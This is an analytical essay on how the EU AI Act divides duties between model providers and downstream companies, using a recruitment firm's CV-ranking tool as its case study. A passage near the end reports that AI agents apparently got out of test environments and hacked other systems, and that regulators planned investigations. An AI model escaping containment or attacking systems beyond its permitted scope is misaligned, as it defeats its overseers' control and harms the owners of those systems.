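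This disclaimer releases a provider from less than Article 4c did, because it leaves the duties in Articles 53 and 55 in place. It is also easier to use, because Article 25 does not require good faith or action against widespread misuse, as the French text did. An employer that ignored the disclaimer would take on a provider's duties without any right to help under that paragraph of Article 25.

The recruitment firm has a different legal position because it built its own tool. Under the fourth paragraph, the firm and the model provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the firm needs to comply. A model provider cannot avoid this duty with a disclaimer or by releasing its general-purpose model as open source, although suppliers of other open-source components are exempt. The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier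 might provide, making clear that models count.

The Act does not specify what the agreement must contain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, sees some benefit in that flexibility, but warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if they find the duty too uncertain or demanding. He wrote for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series supported by members including Apple and Microsoft. His concern is plausible, since the paragraph does not oblige a model provider to accept the firm as a customer. The AI Office may recommend model contract terms, but these would be voluntary.

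### Which demands the Act met

The final Act and its 2026 amendments met the campaigners' demands unevenly:

| Demand | Who made it | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for downstream companies | Engler and Renda; Parliament, with support from the Ada Lovelace Institute | In part: Article 53 requires it, except for most open-source models |
| Safety duties on all foundation models | Parliament, with support from the Ada Lovelace Institute | In part: only for models with systemic risk |
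| Third-party assessment before release | Ada Lovelace Institute | Not at all |
| Staged release through structured access | Ada Lovelace Institute | Not at all |
| Notice to regulators when a large training run begins | Ada Lovelace Institute | In part: providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the computing threshold or learning that they will |
| Model transfer for high-risk uses | Engler | Not at all: Article 25 offers only technical access |
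| Exemption for open-source release | Engler | In part: it covers documentation, but not copyright, training summaries or systemic risk |
| No general exemption for open-source models | Ada Lovelace Institute | In part: models with systemic risk keep all their duties |
| No escape by disclaimer | AI Now Institute; Ada Lovelace Institute | In part: Article 4c is gone, but Article 25(2) keeps a narrower escape |
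| "Deployers" instead of "users" | Google; Parliament; Ada Lovelace Institute | In full |
| A central AI Office | Parliament, with support from the Ada Lovelace Institute | In full |

A match between the wording a company requested and the wording of the Act proves little, as Google's request shows. Williams reports that Google wanted the term "deployers" to separate general-purpose providers from the businesses that apply their systems. Google was willing to supply those businesses with information but wanted no further obligations. The Act adopted the term but not that division of duties. Under the Act, a company that builds a recruitment tool on Google's model is a provider, and Google has duties of its own.

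### How far influence can be shown

Edwards's paper came out six weeks before the French proposal, so it could have influenced the presidency. Engler's main publications came out four to six months after the proposal and cannot have caused it. But governments had discussed the Slovenian draft on 11 January, well before Edwards published. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) described several governments' comments on Article 52a and noted that France was considering moving it to Article 4a. The French proposal refers only to the Council's earlier work. Williams credits a "backlash" for the reversal but does not establish whose criticism had an effect.

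Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, recalls that the institute and others pointed out the gap in the Commission's August 2021 consultation, seven months before Edwards's paper. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) is partly an account of his own work, and its author's note credits him with contributing to the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. He knows the events well but has an interest in showing that the early warnings mattered. The institute also funded Engler and Renda's study, so that study was not fully independent of the institute's own efforts.

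Uuk argues that ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore", contrary to the common account that it exposed a gap nobody had seen. The dates support him, since ambassadors had settled the Council's position twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Benifei had called for the full set of requirements in mid-2022. ChatGPT better explains why the issue became urgent in 2023 and why Parliament focused on foundation models than why lawmakers first took it up.

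Similar wording is weak evidence of which campaigner influenced legislators, because the campaigners borrowed from each other and a legislator could have taken the argument from any of them. In October 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute repeated AI Now's objection to a "standard legal disclaimer" almost word for word, including the description of downstream companies that "lack the resources, access and ability to mitigate all risks". It also cited an October 2022 article by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, about the danger of small firms bearing obligations better suited to the original developers.

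There is some evidence of direct contact. In *Ada in Europe*, the Ada Lovelace Institute says it "supported the EU institutions in conceptualising" a stronger AI Office. It also says that Paul Nemitz, a senior Commission adviser, co-chaired one of its working groups, but that group dealt with the future of data. Sabrina Küspert, who co-wrote the Institute's 2023 article on value chains, later joined the AI Office. Her move shows that the Commission valued her expertise, but it came too late to explain the text of the Act.

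Parliament had already adopted most of the Institute's successful proposals, such as the AI Office and the term "deployers". Legislators rejected or weakened the main demands the Institute added in October 2023. This suggests that it helped to defend Parliament's position more than it changed the final text. Engler's case for giving downstream companies information fits Articles 25 and 53, but the French proposal had included such a duty before he and Renda published their study.

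The evidence of influence is stronger for the governments that opposed binding rules. Within about ten days of the joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, the presidency proposed "very limited" obligations and codes of practice, saying it had considered the governments' latest feedback. The three countries also had large votes in the Council. The Act still imposes binding duties instead of relying on self-regulation, but it lets providers use a voluntary code to show that they meet those duties.

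## What the duties deliver to companies that build on a model

Article 53 has required model providers to supply documentation since August 2025, but the recruitment firm does not yet have to use it. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III to December 2027, so the firm can sell its CV-ranking tool for another year without a conformity assessment. No company has yet had to rely on these documents in a mandatory assessment. The evidence on whether the documents are good enough therefore comes from legal analysis, a compliance toolkit developed with a bank, and studies of what developers publish.

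### What the recruitment firm can obtain

The firm is entitled to the Annex XII documentation, some of which is directly useful. For example, the firm can use the maximum input size to work out how many CVs it can send at once, but not whether the scores become less reliable as the batch grows.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns the Annex XII items into a standard form. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), providers that sign it must publish contact details, send downstream companies up-to-date documentation within 14 days of a request, and keep old versions for ten years. These companies can also ask for further information they need to comply, but providers may protect their trade secrets.

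Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not include the form. A firm that builds on a Meta or xAI model has the same rights under Article 53 as other firms, but neither company has promised to answer its requests within 14 days.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a case very close to the firm's. Researchers in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo considered a tool that uses another company's model, without fine-tuning it, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. They broke the Act's requirements for such a tool down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The questions include which CV features the firm assumes will predict job performance, and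 whether the firm can see how the score is computed, including the steps inside the other company's model.

A firm with only API access can gather a good deal of evidence. It can delete one item at a time from a CV and record how the score changes, submit fictional applicants who differ only in sex or native language, and log every input and output. For open models, Punzi and colleagues list further evidence, such as an analysis of which features affected a score. This supports Engler's view that a company can prove more about a model when it has the model itself. But a firm can test for discrimination, probably the most serious risk in recruitment, largely through the API.

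The firm's main difficulty is explaining and correcting what it finds. Punzi and colleagues point out that everything in Annex XII is also in Annex XI, the documentation for regulators, which additionally covers the reasons for design choices. The code's form largely keeps this division. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated their toolkit in real recruitment, so their study identifies the questions a firm would have to answer, but not how many it would be unable to answer.

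| What the firm must show | What Annex XII gives it | What it would have to negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Type and origin of the training data, and how the provider curated it | Results of bias tests and known gaps in the data |
| Risk management | Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Risks the provider has found and what it did about them |
| Accuracy | Input formats and size limits | How performance varies between groups of people and kinds of document |
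| Robustness | Architecture and size of the model | Known weaknesses and notice of updates |
| Record-keeping | Nothing specific | Logs from the provider's servers |

How much the gap on data matters depends on how one reads Article 10, which sets the data requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that "training data" may mean only the data the downstream company uses for fine-tuning, or it may include everything the model provider trained on. On the broader reading, the downstream company might need to know the origin and original purpose of all the personal data in the model's training set. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) takes the narrower view, under which a downstream company documents the layers it controls and passes on the provider's documentation for the rest.

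The narrower reading is more workable. It would remove one of the worst features of the 2021 draft, because a firm of ten people would not be expected to vouch for text collected from much of the internet. But it would not make the tool fairer. If the model learned from its training data to give lower scores to people with career breaks, the firm would still have to deal with those scores under the rules on risk management and accuracy.

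### What the firm has to negotiate

The written agreement under Article 25(4) has to cover whatever is missing from the documentation. Schnurr proposes that these agreements at least require the supplier to provide any information relevant to compliance that the downstream company cannot reasonably obtain itself. By that standard, the firm has a fairly weak claim to the provider's test results on men's and women's names, because it can run such a test through the API. It has a much stronger claim to warnings about updates and to logs, since high-risk systems must record events automatically but companies that use an API typically have no access to the logs on the model's side.

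Model updates could be expensive for a company that builds on the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a vendor of recruitment software that switches to a newer version of the underlying model, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. This may be a substantial modification, and the vendor would then need a new conformity assessment unless the original one had provided for the change. A vendor that learns of an update only when its tool's scores shift has no time to prepare for a new assessment.

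The firm may not have a contract with the model provider. Many companies buy access through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, so their agreement is with the cloud company. Schnurr suggests that each company should then pass requests up the chain to its own supplier. That is more practical than expecting the firm to track down every supplier, but Article 25(4) covers only the firm's own suppliers and largely doesn't address what those suppliers can demand from others.

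Schnurr would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. Article 25(4) contains no such exception, and adding one through guidance would restore much of the loophole that the Ada Lovelace Institute opposed. He is partly concerned about services such as search engines, which may not know that an AI recruitment agent is using them. That is a good reason to exempt the search engine, but a weaker reason to exempt the company whose model produces the agent's scores.

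The law is unclear when a firm builds on a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, rather than on the model alone. Schnurr treats this as changing the system's purpose, so the chatbot's provider can refuse help under Article 25(2) if it has prohibited high-risk uses. He is unsure whether the provider would still have to cooperate under Article 25(4).

Small firms would benefit most from standard contract terms, because they lack the lawyers to draft their own and the bargaining power to insist on them. The AI Office had not published its voluntary terms when Punzi and colleagues wrote in November 2026. As substitutes, they point to model clauses for public procurement, drafted with the Commission's support, and sample clauses from the Society for Computers and Law. A small firm can propose either set to a large model provider, but the provider does not have to accept it.

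### What reaches the employer and the applicants

Article 53 documentation goes to companies that build AI systems. The employer only uses one, so it depends on the firm's instructions, which should explain, for example, which languages and groups of applicants the firm's tests covered. The firm can warn the employer about a weakness only if the model provider has disclosed it or the firm has found it itself.

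An applicant may eventually ask the employer for an explanation. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to learn from the deployer what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The firm can help by removing a career break from the applicant's CV and showing the employer that the score rises. It cannot show what happened inside a closed model. The justification that the model prints next to the score is also generated text and may not reflect how the model produced the score.

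Punzi and colleagues therefore see the lack of information as a problem for the whole chain. It makes compliance harder for the firm and oversight harder for the employer, and it leaves applicants less able to challenge a decision.

### When adapting a model makes the firm a model provider

If the firm fine-tunes the model on past applications, it could become a model provider too, with documentation duties of its own. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's overview, the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative test is whether the modification took more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

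Very few companies will reach that threshold. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a short piece of text. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore took:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The threshold for modifying this model is one-third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^19 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. At roughly 1,000 tokens per CV, the firm would be using 100,000 CVs and would need five billion to become a model provider. In either case, it is the provider of a high-risk system.

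The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification changes the risk. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg examined the version of the one-third rule that the AI Office had proposed for consultation. They cite research showing that even minimal fine-tuning can make a model behave in unexpected and harmful ways. They would keep the threshold but add "consequence scanning", a short, structured check for new risks. Under their proposal, a company that crossed the threshold or found a major new risk would normally become a model provider.

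Their test would make little difference to the recruitment firm, which has to test its tool under the high-risk rules anyway. It would matter more for car insurance, which is not on the high-risk list. An insurer could fine-tune a chatbot on a small set of skewed customer data and make it discriminate, yet stay far below the compute threshold. But companies would lose a clear rule and have to judge for themselves which risks are major.

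Hacker and Holweg also argue that a company should count as a model provider if it puts its own name on someone else's model. The Act has such a rule for high-risk systems, and they would extend it to models by analogy. If regulators agreed, a company that presented the model inside its tool as its own could become a model provider without changing the model.

### How complete the documentation is

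Providers can send Annex XII documentation to their customers privately, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Researchers have instead looked at model cards on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports that Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 cards against Annex IV, the list of documentation required for high-risk systems. The cards usually contained technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability. Annex IV requires more than Article 53 requires of model providers, so these gaps do not show that the developers broke the law. But a company that tried to document a high-risk system from a public model card would usually lack much of the safety and interpretability information it needs.

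Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million model, dataset and application cards in September 2026. Only 1,394, or about 0.03%, referred to the AI Act in a relevant way. Of these, 1,129 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, which tended to address who was responsible rather than how anyone had complied. Some developers simply told users in the EU that the Act applied to them.

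A developer can comply with the Act without mentioning it, and many of these models may fall under the open-source exemption. The exemption requires developers to publish information about the model, and many publish very little, so Mojica-Hanke and colleagues doubt that all the developers who rely on it qualify. Large commercial providers, whose models the recruitment firm is more likely to use, make up only a tiny part of the sample.

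Signing the code of practice does not guarantee good documentation either. In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Veale and Quintais (2025) found significant omissions and misstatements in the code, some of which could put providers that rely on it at risk of breaking the Act. They also found possible loopholes in how the Act treats fine-tuning, open-source models and non-commercial models.

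### Whether the benefit justifies the burden

These findings suggest that the Act might burden model providers without helping downstream companies much. A provider must document a model even if nobody uses it for anything high-risk. Schnurr warns that a provider with thousands of customers may also receive many broad or speculative requests, which would delay its answers to legitimate ones. Despite this work, the recruitment firm still lacks some of the evidence it needs.

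Teichmann (2026) takes a much more favourable view in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. He argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, and that the Act largely achieves this. In his account, the model provider trains a robust model and discloses its limits, the company that builds the system validates it for a particular use, and the deployer monitors the results. He concludes that no company has to do more than it can.

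That division of work is sensible, but the Act does not fully require it. Article 53 mainly requires providers to write documentation and respect copyright, although Teichmann reads it as requiring them to reduce risks before release. The accuracy requirement in Article 15 applies to the provider of the high-risk system, so the recruitment firm is responsible for meeting it even if the fault is in the model.

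Hacker and Holweg give a stronger defence. They use Calabresi's principle to argue that one developer can act at the source more cheaply than a thousand customers can separately. But this argument supports testing by the model provider more than it supports documentation. If the documents contain no test results, all thousand customers still have to run the tests themselves. Hacker and Holweg therefore want model providers to test the base model and publish what they find, while customers test their adapted versions, much as Brown proposed in 2023.

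Providers already have to record their evaluations for regulators, so sharing more results need not create much extra paperwork. The main drawback is the loss of confidentiality. Article 53 lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII in light of technological developments, so it could try to add evaluation results or bias-detection methods to Annex XII without a new law, although providers could still invoke trade secrets.

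Schnurr suggests that a regulator or a trusted third party could examine the most sensitive information on the downstream company's behalf. The company would learn, without seeing the details, that someone had checked the provider's work. Companies could arrange for a private third party by contract, but Article 25(4) does not provide for sending the information to a regulator instead of the downstream company.

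### Enforcement, delay and liability

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 89 lets downstream companies complain to the AI Office about a model provider. The recruitment firm could use this if its supplier ignores a request, though complaining might antagonise a company it depends on.

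The first major cases may be unrelated to documentation. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". Schnurr discusses this boundary for more ordinary practices, such as letting the public try unreleased models on comparison websites. He notes that the Act has a regulated procedure for testing high-risk systems in the real world, but none for general-purpose models. On a broad reading of the exemption, a provider's safety duties might not apply to an unreleased model even after it had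 caused harm outside the laboratory.

The postponement of the high-risk rules affects the recruitment firm more directly. It gives the AI Office time to publish contract terms and standards bodies time to finish the overdue technical standards, but it also weakens the firm's position in negotiations. Schnurr interprets Article 25(4) as covering only information that a company needs for a specific legal obligation, so until December 2027 a model provider can reply that the firm has no such obligation yet.

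Fines do not compensate an applicant who loses a job because of an unfair score. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue. As Teichmann explains, if a company had broken a rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. He describes the proposal as pending, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

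The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under this law. The directive will rarely help rejected job applicants, because it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone. They would usually have to rely on equality law and sue the employer, which knows less about the model than either the company that modified it or the original provider.
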